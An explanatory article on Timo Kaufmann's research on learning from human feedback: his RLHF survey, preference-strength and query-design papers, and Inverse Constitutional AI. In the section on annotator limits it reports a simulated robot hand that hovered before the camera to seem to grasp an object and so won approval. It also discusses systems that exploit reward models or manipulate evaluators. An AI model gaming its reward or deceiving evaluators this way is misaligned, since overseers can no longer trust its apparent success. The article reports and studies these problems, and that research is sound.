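# Timo Kaufmann's work on learning from human feedback and recovering principles from preferences

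## Who is Timo Kaufmann, and how does his survey define learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards an objective that the system learns from people's judgements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer has to specify the objective in advance. RLHF became widely known through chat assistants, but researchers had developed much of it earlier on simulated robots and video games.

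Timo Kaufmann is a machine learning researcher at LMU Munich who has published on RLHF since 2023. He is the lead author of a long survey of the field and a co-author of *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which presents a method for turning records of people's choices into short lists of readable principles. His known views come mostly from joint papers, so he shares them with his co-authors.

### Kaufmann and the Munich group

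Kaufmann is a doctoral student and research assistant. His staff page, LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann*, lists him at the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, which Eyke Hüllermeier holds. He writes there that he aims to combine reinforcement learning with preference learning, so that agents "solve the right problems efficiently and robustly". He was still a doctoral student in June 2026, when he began six months in London as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, according to LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026). His team there, Amplified Oversight, works on how people can reliably oversee increasingly capable models.

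Preference learning, the other half of that aim, is the branch of machine learning that works from relative judgements, such as "A is better than B". Hüllermeier has worked on it for more than twenty years. In 2004 he and Johannes Fürnkranz published a method called ranking by pairwise comparison, which breaks the problem of ordering many items into small yes-or-no problems. To rank five items, it trains ten classifiers, one for each pair, and combines their predictions into an order. The group still works on this line of research. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Kaufmann and Hüllermeier, uses the same method as one of its starting points.

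Hüllermeier also co-wrote one of the two 2011 papers that first trained behaviour directly on comparisons. Those papers started the field of preference-based reinforcement learning, which RLHF grew out of. Kaufmann's survey therefore belongs to the older tradition, and its choice of material reflects that.

### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) acts in some environment and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. In RLHF nobody supplies the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a loop that estimates it from people's answers:

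1. The policy acts, and the software stores recordings of what it did. At the start the behaviour is random.
2. The software selects queries, most often pairs of short clips from those recordings.
3. An annotator answers each query, for instance by marking the better clip. The answer is a label, and it goes into a growing dataset.
4. The software fits a reward model to all the labels so far. The reward model is usually a neural network that gives a score to any piece of behaviour.
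5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores.
6. The changed policy behaves in new ways, the new behaviour supplies new queries, and the loop starts again.

In a well-known 2017 demonstration, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are awkward to specify in code. They used about 900 comparisons between pairs of clips, which took less than an hour of human feedback. For language models, the comparison is usually between two replies to the same prompt.

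The repetition matters because a reward model trained only on early, clumsy behaviour has no data on good behaviour. It also creates a difficulty that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks, because the policy has to adapt to new scores for the same actions each time the reward model changes.

Step 4 needs some assumption about how an annotator's choice relates to what the annotator values. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each option a number, its utility $R$, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between the two utilities:

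$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

If $A$ is worth 1 more than $B$, the annotator chooses $A$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With no gap, the probability is 50%, and with a gap of 3, the annotator chooses the better option about 95% of the time. Training seeks the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. If the reward model puts $A$ ahead by 1, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ when the annotator chose $A$ and about four times as large (1.31) when the annotator chose $B$. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually puts $B$ ahead.

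In a control task, the utility of a clip is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps, with later steps sometimes weighted less. This makes it possible to turn a judgment of a whole clip into rewards for single actions, which a reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

The 73% is a forecast, and a model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether such forecasts are right. A reward model may pick the better reply nearly every time and still be wrong about which choices are close. A model is calibrated if the events it gives a 73% chance happen 73% of the time. When Thies and colleagues checked reward models from a popular benchmark, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a decent guide to whether the probabilities are right, but they still need to be checked.

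The annotator in this loop doesn't have to be a person. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model does much of the judging. In the original version, a model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and the developers trained it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replaced human labels about harmlessness. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas earlier versions listed standalone principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a paper Kaufmann co-wrote, reverses constitutional AI by deriving principles from choices.

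### What the survey includes

Kaufmann wrote the survey with Paul Weng, Viktor Bengs and Hüllermeier. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They present it as the "canonical continuation" of a 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning by Christian Wirth and colleagues.

Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as broader than preference-based reinforcement learning because it admits more kinds of feedback. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses relative judgements, and the 2017 survey concentrated on choices between two behaviours. But if the goal is to learn an objective that exists only in people's heads, these choices are just one source of evidence. People can also show what they want by correcting a robot's arm, describing what went wrong, or wincing.

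To keep so wide a subject in hand, they apply four criteria:

- The system learns a reward model and trains its policy on that.
- People define the objective. Advice that helps an agent towards a goal that somebody has already coded does not count.
- Feedback is interactive and online, meaning that people respond to behaviour while the system is still learning. Pure imitation of recorded demonstrations falls outside, though the authors accept demonstrations as a way to initialise a reward model that later feedback refines.
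- The process is scalable and asynchronous, so that training does not stall whenever the human is slow or absent. A trainer who hands out a reward for every action in real time would fail this test.

The first criterion makes the survey narrower than its predecessor in one respect. Wirth and colleagues mainly covered methods that learn a policy from preferences without a reward model. Kaufmann and his co-authors largely omit these methods on the ground that reward models have since become dominant. "Continuation" fairly describes the subject's history, but the 2017 survey covers more of the older methods that skip the reward model.

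Although most public interest in RLHF concerns language models, Kaufmann and his co-authors emphasise control and robotics because, they say, many of the fundamental techniques originate there. Language models get a section of their own. A robot's behaviour unfolds over time, so people can give feedback on a single movement, a few seconds or a whole attempt, and can intervene halfway through, whereas annotators of chat replies mostly judge a finished text. The survey therefore has a much richer vocabulary for feedback than training chat assistants would usually require.

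### Six attributes of feedback

Kaufmann and his co-authors adapted the six attributes in that vocabulary from a 2023 framework by Yannick Metz and colleagues, and use them to sort eleven classes of feedback. Seven classes can train a reward model on their own: critique, comparisons, judgements about progress within one recording, rough proxy rewards, social signals such as facial expressions, improvements to the agent's behaviour, and natural language. Two more, emergency stops and labels that mark what is important in a scene, can only supplement these. The last two, feature traces and similarity queries, help a system learn which features of a situation matter before it learns any rewards.

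Comparisons and emergency stops differ on most of the attributes:

| Attribute | What it records | Comparisons | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arity | How many behaviours the person judges together | Two or more | One |
| Involvement | Whether the person watches, acts or shares control | Watches | Watches |
| Granularity | Whether the feedback concerns a step, a segment or a whole episode | Usually a segment | A whole episode |
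| Abstraction | Whether the person judges raw behaviour or features of it | Usually raw behaviour | Raw behaviour |
| Explicitness | Whether the person means to give feedback | Explicit | Implicit |
| Intent | What the person is trying to do | Evaluate | Pursue their own goal ("literal") |

Take a robot that carries a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. In a comparison, the annotator watches one clip in which the cup passes over the laptop and one in which it goes around, and marks the second. The reward model learns that going around has the higher utility. With an emergency stop, a bystander sees the cup heading for the laptop and hits the button. Hong Jun Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020 to read this as a choice too: the person prefers the robot standing still from that moment on to the robot carrying on. But the stop contains no information about the route that the robot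 should have taken, and stops are rare. For these reasons Kaufmann and colleagues recommend them only as a supplement. (Their classification wobbles a little here. They introduce stops as an active type of feedback and then list the person's involvement as observation, presumably because the person offers no alternative action.)

The distinction in the table's last row affects the inference. The bystander is only protecting a laptop, while the annotator is teaching and may exaggerate or simplify to get a point across. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argued in 2020 that people behave differently in these two situations, which suggests that a reward model should assume a different kind of human in each. In their results, however, a system that wrongly assumed the person wasn't trying to teach sometimes inferred the reward better.

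In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use nine dimensions rather than six attributes, including the size of the set from which a person chooses and whether the behaviour actually took place. There is probably no correct number. A classification like this is useful mainly for showing which combinations nobody has tried and for choosing a type of feedback that suits the people available.

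### Why comparisons, and what they cost

Comparisons are among the most common types of feedback, and the survey's case for them over ratings is that a rating's baseline can shift. Someone who rates a clip 6 out of 10 is comparing it with something, usually what the system has been doing lately. As the policy improves, the same clip may drop to a 4 even though the annotator's values haven't changed. In a comparison, the baseline is the other clip, which the annotator can see and the experimenter controls. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which comparisons showed less bias and inconsistency than ratings, and they note that the advantage holds even when a large AI model gives the feedback.

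Some pairs have no clear winner, and experimenters handle them differently. Many let the annotator declare a tie, which counts as a 50% chance for each side in the reward model. Some add an "incomparable" button and discard those pairs. Others force a choice because they think true ties are too rare to matter.

Each comparison carries very little information, since a choice between two options gives at most one bit. A full ranking of four replies has 24 possible outcomes, so it gives up to about 4.6 bits, and the annotator has to read the prompt only once, but ranking is harder work. With so little evidence per label, many different reward models fit the same data, some for the wrong reasons. The survey cites Jeremy Tien and colleagues (2023), who found that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to giving weight to irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the annotators'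 choices.

Above all, a single choice leaves out the strength of the preference. If a hundred people judged the same pair and 73 chose $A$, the gap would be about 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. In large-scale RLHF, a given pair often gets just one judgement, which shows the direction of the gap but almost nothing about its size. Knowing the size of some gaps makes it possible to calculate others without asking anyone. If $A$ beats $C$ by 2 and beats $B$ by only 0.5, then $B$ beats $C$ by 1.5.

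In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) address this problem by inferring preference strength from data recorded alongside the choice, such as how fast the annotator answered or how far several annotators agreed. These signs are noisy. For example, a quick answer from a slow reader may indicate a stronger preference than a quick answer from a fast one. The method therefore ranks comparisons by strength only within groups where the sign should be consistent, such as one annotator's answers. It then trains the reward model to assign larger utility gaps to the comparisons ranked as stronger. When a group contains a single comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

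In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the ordinary method with 61 to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a real dataset of judgements about chatbot replies with four annotations per pair, the results depended on which sign of preference strength was used. Using agreement between annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, an outside test of reward models, by 3 percentage points, and matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications, which made the times less informative.

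The 30% saving is real, but it counts pairs, and the agreement signal required four people to judge each one, so the reduction in labeling effort is less than 30%. Response times would have been more useful because they can be recorded with every label without extra work.

### Which questions to ask

If each answer carries little information, choosing the questions well should help. Kaufmann and colleagues review more than twenty selection strategies and find that most of them pick questions whose answers the reward model is uncertain about. But this uncertainty can be of two kinds, and one common measure does not distinguish between them.

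Suppose the software trains two reward models on the same labels and compares their forecasts. On one pair of clips, both models give $A$ a 50% chance of being preferred. On another, one model gives $A$ 90% and the other gives it 10%. The average entropy of the forecasts, a standard measure of unpredictability, is higher for the first pair (1 bit against about 0.47). But an annotator would find that pair hard to judge, and the label would teach the models little because they already agree that the chance is even. On the second pair, one of the models must be badly wrong, and a label helps to show which. Kaufmann and his co-authors therefore warn against average entropy, though several published systems use it, and favour measures of disagreement between models.

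Uncertainty alone is not enough to choose a good question either. Even if the answer is uncertain, a question is wasted when it concerns behaviour that the current policy will never produce, so some methods favour recent recordings. Early in training, a query may compare a terrible clip with an irrelevant one, which people struggle to judge. Questions that are good individually may be redundant in a batch. And if a person is waiting at the screen, a decent question now may be better than the ideal one in a minute. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that some of these aims are compatible. Choosing questions by expected information gain tends to produce ones that people find easy, because a question that the annotator would answer at random yields little information.

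Selecting queries by uncertainty usually works best in the experiments that the survey covers, but random selection did about as well in some of the tests by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and by Borja Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. Kaufmann and his co-authors call this surprising and leave open which method suits which task. One plausible reason is that random samples are diverse and take little computation by default, while uncertainty-based methods need extra work to achieve both.

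Kaufmann has also continued to work on query design. His page in a bibliographic database of computer scientists lists two conference papers on the subject from 2025. *DUO* concerns queries that are diverse, uncertain and close to what the current policy does. *Comparing Comparisons* concerns a new type of query meant to be both informative and easy to answer.

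## Where do Kaufmann and his coauthors see the limits of human feedback?

Better questions help only if the answers reflect what the annotator values. The Bradley-Terry model assumes they do. In this model, every option has a fixed utility, and annotators pick the better one with some random error. In the survey, Kaufmann and colleagues collect evidence that people often don't behave this way, and that training can amplify the errors.

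### Preferences that depend on the question

People often form a preference while answering a question, instead of reporting one they already had, so the way of asking shapes the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues take this finding from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. People may choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss rather than a gain. The start and end of an experience tend to count for more than the middle, so an annotator may judge a robot more harshly for stumbling in the last second of a clip than for stumbling halfway through. The order of the clips also affects judgments, because annotators learn the task as they go, compare new clips with earlier ones, and eventually tire. Hritik Bansal and colleagues found in 2024 that the form of the answer matters too, since preferences inferred from ratings often contradict those inferred from rankings,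 for both human and AI annotators.

Random labeling errors matter less because they average out as labels accumulate. But if every annotator gives too much weight to the last second of a clip, the reward model will learn to do the same, however many labels are collected.

Annotators also reward what they can easily check. Tom Hosking and colleagues found in 2024 that people who judge chatbot replies tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, because checking facts takes outside help. OpenAI researchers had met a similar problem in 2017 with a simulated robot hand. The hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object, and the annotators approved because they could not judge depth in a flat video. In both cases the labels correctly record what people preferred on the evidence they had, so a more accurate reward model would reproduce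 their mistake more closely.

### Testing on simulated people

Many RLHF experiments would never reveal such problems, because they involve no people. The researchers take a benchmark with a known reward, such as a game score, and write a program that always prefers the clip with the higher reward. In the 2023 workshop paper *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue that this simulated feedback is not enough. They still want it as a core part of testing, since it is cheap and allows fair comparisons between methods, but they complain that the field has neglected the collection of feedback while refining its algorithms.

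Unlike simulated annotators, human annotators can be inconsistent or late. They misunderstand the task, get distracted, or click the same side every time to finish sooner, which survey researchers call straightlining. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, one annotator disrupted training on a task by departing from the usual schedule. Financial incentives are not a simple fix. Kaufmann and colleagues cite several studies in which performance bonuses failed to improve labels, and others in which higher pay produced more labels but not better ones.

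Simulation also distorts comparisons between methods, because it usually measures human effort by the number of labels. A method that needs 500 difficult answers will look better than one that needs 600 easy ones, even if people could give the 600 in half the time.

It is uncertain how much all this harms RLHF. Much of the evidence in the 2023 paper comes from web surveys and other labelling work, and its authors knew of no study that had measured fatigue or distraction in RLHF. Simulations can also underestimate how well human feedback works. Christiano and colleagues sometimes got better results from people than from the program with access to the true reward, probably because people gave credit for progress towards the goal, which made the task easier to learn.

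### Disagreement, and whose preferences count

The survey gives agreement rates from three early OpenAI papers on language models. The raw rates are hard to compare because Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four texts, where random choices would agree 25% of the time, instead of two, where they would agree 50% of the time. The last column below rescales the rates so that chance is 0 and full agreement is 100, assuming the later papers used two-way choices.

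| Paper | Who is compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (2020) | Researchers and annotators, sentiment task | 38% | 17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2020) | Researchers and annotators, summaries | 46% | 28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2020) | Researchers with each other | 60% | 47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Researchers and annotators, summaries | 77% | 54 |
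| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73% | 46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Annotators with each other | 73% | 45 |

Nisan Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions and commented on their work. This probably explains most of the improvement over Ziegler's figures, though the tasks were not identical. But the researchers agreed with each other no more than before. Long Ouyang's annotators reached a similar level of agreement, though the team had screened them, partly for agreement with researchers. Good management seems to bring annotators' judgments closer to those of the people who hire them, but it leaves a good deal of disagreement that training cannot remove.

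Disagreement between annotators limits the measured accuracy of any reward model. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, a model that always predicts the more popular choice will match a single annotator's label at most about 84% of the time (because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that RLHF does not specify whose preferences the system should follow. Suppose 60 people out of 100 strongly prefer short replies and 40 strongly prefer long ones. Fitting a single reward model to their choices gives a utility gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ in favour of short replies. The gap would be the same if all 100 people leaned slightly towards short replies and chose them 60% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward writes short replies for everyone.

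Some researchers instead learn several reward models, as Michiel Bakker and colleagues did in 2022 to look for statements that people with different views could accept. Learning a single average is more common, according to the survey. Separate models keep the disagreement visible, but developers still have to choose a rule for combining them, and they cannot get that rule from preference data.

### How reliable is an annotator?

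A weak preference and a careless annotator produce similar data as well. The usual remedy is to add a rationality coefficient, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B)))}$$

With a utility gap of 1, an annotator with β = 0 is guessing and picks the better option 50% of the time. This rises to 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2, and over 99% at β = 5. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1 for everyone.

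β and the utility gap appear only as a product. An annotator with β = 2 and a gap of 1 picks $A$ 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with β = 1 and a gap of 2. Doubling β and halving every gap leaves all the predicted choices the same, so no number of comparisons can separate β from the size of the gaps.

For a single annotator in a control task, this is mostly harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It matters when the software pools feedback from several people. If one annotator picks $A$ 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the second may be half as reliable or may care half as much. The software can estimate their relative reliability if it treats their utilities as the same, but that rules out the differences in values from the previous example.

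Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues (2023) got around the problem by gathering feedback on a task whose utilities they already knew, so that β was the only unknown. Estimating β improved learning and helped to choose the type of feedback, since demonstrations were more informative when people were highly rational and comparisons were more informative when they were less so. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this kind of calibration infeasible for most tasks, because people usually turn to RLHF when nobody can write the utilities down. They list better ways of estimating β, including how it changes with fatigue, among the important open problems.

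Even a perfectly reliable annotator's answers would give only the order of the options, not the strength of the preference. Someone who never errs picks $A$ every time, whether $A$ is better by 0.1 or by 10. Mistakes carry information about strength because people make more of them when the options are close.

Some patterns of choice fit no set of utilities. For example, three annotators might rank three replies as $A, B, C$; as $B, C, A$; and as $C, A, B$. Each annotator is consistent, but as a group they prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$, each by two to one. Bradley-Terry cannot represent this cycle. Its best fit gives all three replies the same utility and predicts that each reply in a pair will be preferred 50% of the time, when the group actually prefers one of them 67% of the time.

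The survey describes a newer line of theory, Nash learning from human feedback, that drops the utilities. It sets up a game in which two policies each propose an output, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy picks each reply a third of the time. Whether the added complexity is justified depends on how common such cycles are in real data, and the survey gives no figure for that.

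### Optimising the wrong reward

Even with consistent annotators, the reward model is an approximation fitted to limited data. Policy training then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, and behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the reward model scores it wrongly.

Suppose several replies are equally good, and a reward model scores them with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The best score will be about 1.5 above average among 10 replies and about 3.2 above average among 1,000. The chosen reply is no better than the others in either case, so a more thorough search only makes the scores more misleading. Real replies differ in quality, so optimisation helps at first, but Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) in which optimising too hard against a fixed reward model made performance worse.

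The survey covers three kinds of remedy. Developers can keep collecting labels on what the policy currently does, so that annotators see the exploits and mark them down. They can improve the reward model, for instance by training several and comparing their scores. Or they can restrain the policy, which is common for language models:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

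Here $\pi_0$ is typically the model before RLHF, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The scale of the utilities now matters. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so a wrong guess about β changes how far the policy moves from $\pi_0$.

None of these remedies makes a reward model good in general. Lev McKinney and colleagues showed in 2022 that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when developers use it to train a new policy from scratch. The remedies also address only the gap between the reward model and the annotators, so more labels of the same kind will not help when the annotators are wrong, as with the robot hand.

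### Is human feedback enough for alignment?

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues call RLHF an important early step towards aligning AI systems with human values and a foundation to build on. They note that researchers disagree about how far it can solve alignment. They also mention the risk that a system that earns reward from people's feedback may learn to manipulate them into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or to exploit their errors of judgement. They don't try to settle the debate, and refer readers to a critical review by Stephen Casper and others for details.

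In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) discuss many of the same problems but draw a firmer conclusion. In their summary on the forum LessWrong, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, they warn that relying on RLHF without other safety techniques risks "doubling down on flawed approaches". They also propose standards for auditing and disclosure so that outsiders can check how companies use the method.

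In their survey, Kaufmann and his coauthors propose mostly technical future work, including interfaces and algorithms that take human psychology into account, theory with weaker assumptions, and objectives more complex than a single number. They also discuss AI models that write critiques to help annotators judge difficult outputs, and closer integration of the reward model with the policy, so that a system can reason about what it does not yet know about people's wishes. They disagree with Casper and colleagues less about the facts than about what follows from them. Casper and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on safety, since a model that manipulated people or exploited their misjudgements would receive approval in the training data either way. A search found no public statement by Kaufmann on catastrophic risk from AI or on its regulation.

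Later sources suggest that the technical worries have persisted. *RLHF Deciphered* (2025; first version April 2024), a critical analysis in *ACM Computing Surveys*, lists incorrect generalisation, misspecified models and sparse feedback among the limitations of reward models. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book), the two main challenges with preference data today are the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need to collect it on the outputs of the model in training. The need for fresh outputs is closely related to over-optimisation, because old labels give little information about new exploits.

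### What the later papers do about it

Kaufmann's work since the survey has mostly addressed the weaknesses of individual comparisons. The most direct attempt is *ResponseRank*, which infers the strength of a preference from signals such as response time.

Its loss function uses the order of preference strengths as additional information. Within a group of comparable answers, Kaufmann and colleagues rank the comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest and put an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Each comparison's score is the winner's predicted utility minus the loser's. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, then gives the probability of the whole order. It draws one item at a time, and each remaining item's chance of being drawn is proportional to the exponential of its score.

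Suppose that an annotator answered one comparison quickly and another slowly, and that a reward model predicts gaps of 2 and 1 for them. The probability of the observed order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + 1} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + 1} \approx 0.49.$$

If the model had the gaps the wrong way round, the probability would be only about 0.22. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training cannot distinguish these two models, because both predict the right winners and have the same total penalty. The item at 0 makes the loss depend on the direction of each choice, because a model that predicts the wrong winner gives that comparison a negative score, which makes the order less likely.

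The simulated tests used two models of human choice, each with about 8% wrong answers, and gave every group of answers its own random speed. The authors also shuffled the response times as a control, which confirmed that the gains came from the timing. They introduced a measure of how well a reward model learns the strength of preferences, separate from whether it picks the right winners. It correlates the true and predicted sizes of the utility gaps, so 0 means the model has learned nothing about strength and 1 means it has learned the relative sizes perfectly.

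*ResponseRank* therefore eases the problem of missing information about preference strength, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in β. Under reasonable assumptions, rankings of utility gaps can determine the utilities up to a linear transformation, which leaves their unit undetermined. The 2023 criticism of simulated feedback also applies to parts of the paper, because the synthetic tests used artificial response times and the control tasks took their strength signal from simulated returns.

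Two 2025 papers address which questions to ask annotators. In *Comparing Comparisons*, the annotator sees two pairs of behaviours, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then states a preference only for that pair. The first answer gives information about the strength of preferences, and the annotator can skip the harder judgement. Such judgements can be very hard. When *DAPPER* (2025), a robot-learning method from another group, was tested with people, they called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, including Kaufmann, 2025) favours questions about what the policy currently does. This should also help to catch a policy that has begun to exploit its reward model.

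Kaufmann also co-wrote a position paper on human-AI cooperation, published in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2025. It proposes that people and AI systems solve difficult expert problems together, with the person expressing preferences in various ways as they work. Its premise that such problems are far from solved is less true of mathematics, where AI systems resolved several long-standing open problems in 2026.

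## How does Inverse Constitutional AI turn preferences into principles, and how well does it work?

A comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is or the reason for it. To learn why annotators preferred certain replies, someone could read thousands of pairs or train a reward model, but a reader can't find the reasons in the model's millions of parameters. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) proposes having a language model write a short list of rules that would lead to the same choices. Arduin Findeis of the University of Cambridge is the first author, and Kaufmann is a co-author.

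### A constitution as compressed data

Formally, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) looks for the constitution $c$ that solves

$$\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original preferences, $p_M(c)$ for the choices a language model $M$ makes on the same pairs when told to follow $c$, and $n$ for the maximum number of principles, usually five. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, so guessing gives 50%.

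The authors call this compression because a model given the constitution and the unlabelled pairs should reproduce the labels. The saving is mostly in reading time, since a person can read five ten-word rules in seconds but might need an hour for 65 pairs of texts. The rules probably contain more bits than the labels, because 65 choices between two texts contain at most 65 bits.

Five rules cannot cover every consideration behind the labels, so the compression loses information. For example, neither "prefer detail" nor "prefer brevity" describes an annotator who likes long answers about history and short ones about cooking. Quite different lists of rules can also match the labels equally well.

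### One pair through the five steps

One of the paper's synthetic datasets has 30 pairs of replies, ten each about pets, T-shirts and ice cream. A hidden rule for each group determines which reply is labelled as preferred. For pets, it is always the one about a cat. In one pair, the prompt asks for a funny story about a human and their pet. The preferred reply is about a cat called Mr. Whiskers, who hides on top of a refrigerator and knocks down a stack of plates. The other is about a dog called Baxter, who drags his owner after a squirrel.

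In the generation step, a language model reads both stories and the label, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It uses two prompts because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both good and bad traits. One of the two is worded as if the annotator was looking for bad texts. From this pair of stories, the model might propose choosing the text with a cat, the text with the funnier pet, or the text that mentions a refrigerator.

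**Cluster.** The 30 pairs produce many near-duplicate rules, such as "features a cat instead of a dog" and "features a cat as the pet". An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings have similar lists. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the rules.

**Subsample.** The software keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.

**Test.** A language model reads every pair without its label and casts a vote for each remaining rule: first text, second text, or not applicable. The software compares these votes with the labels. With made-up counts, the three rules might do as follows:

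| Select the response that... | Correct | Incorrect | Not applicable | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| features a cat instead of a dog | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| involves a humorous pet-owner interaction | 6 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| mentions a refrigerator | 1 | 0 | 29 | 1 |

In the filtering step, the algorithm drops rules that apply to less than 10% of the pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$. An optional second round of clustering stops near-duplicates from taking several of those places.

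This ranking rewards breadth as well as accuracy. Out of 65 pairs, a rule that applies to 60 and gets 35 right scores 35 − 25 = 10. A rule that applies to ten pairs and gets them all right also scores 10, although the first rule is right just 58% of the time.

Inverse Constitutional AI tests the finished constitution by giving it to a language model along with the two unlabelled stories. The model has to choose a story by the rules, or at random if none applies. If the constitution includes the cat rule, the model should pick the Mr. Whiskers story.

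### Tests with known rules

Findeis and colleagues built three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each. The cat dataset uses rules on which neither people nor models should have a preference. The second uses rules that match chatbots' existing preferences (for truthful, helpful and polite answers), and the third reverses the second's labels. The table gives average agreement over six runs, along with results on real annotators' choices from the AlpacaEval dataset. The default annotator is the same model picking the better text without a constitution, and the inverted default always picks the other text. Both models are 2024 versions, and newer ones have long overtaken them.

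| Labels | Model | With constitution | Default | Inverted default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neutral rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Synthetic, rules the model favours | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic, reversed rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.4% | 0% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-4o | 68.5% | 72.6% | 28.0% |
| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.4% | 64.9% | 33.1% |
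| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 26.9% | 72.3% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.5% | 35.9% | 66.7% |

The constitution made a very large difference on neutral and reversed rules, but lowered the score by about eight points where the default annotator was already perfect. The synthetic constitutions were tested on the same 30 pairs used to generate them, so these results are a proof of concept and don't show how well the constitutions work on new pairs. A small reward model, fine-tuned and tested on the same pairs, scored 100% on all three datasets.

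The paper appears to misstate one of its hidden rules. It gives the colour rule as green over blue, but the best constitution for that dataset favours blue. That constitution reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which would hardly be possible if ten of them had favoured green. The labels probably favoured blue, in which case the method found the rule in the data.

On the neutral dataset, agreement also rose with the number of rules, from 52% with one to 75% with three and 90% with ten. A perfect rule about cats would settle ten of the thirty pairs, and guessing on the other twenty would bring expected agreement to 67%. The single-rule result was lower, so either the single rules were poor or the model used its own preferences where the rule didn't apply.

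### Tests on real annotators

AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of model answers, each judged by four people. In each run, Inverse Constitutional AI built a constitution from the majority choices on 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others.

On the original labels, GPT-4o scored about four points lower with a constitution than without one. The authors hadn't expected an improvement, because developers had already trained these models on similar preferences. They were testing whether a readable list of principles could roughly match the default, and it did. This is weak evidence for the constitutions, though, because a model that ignored them would have scored 72.6%.

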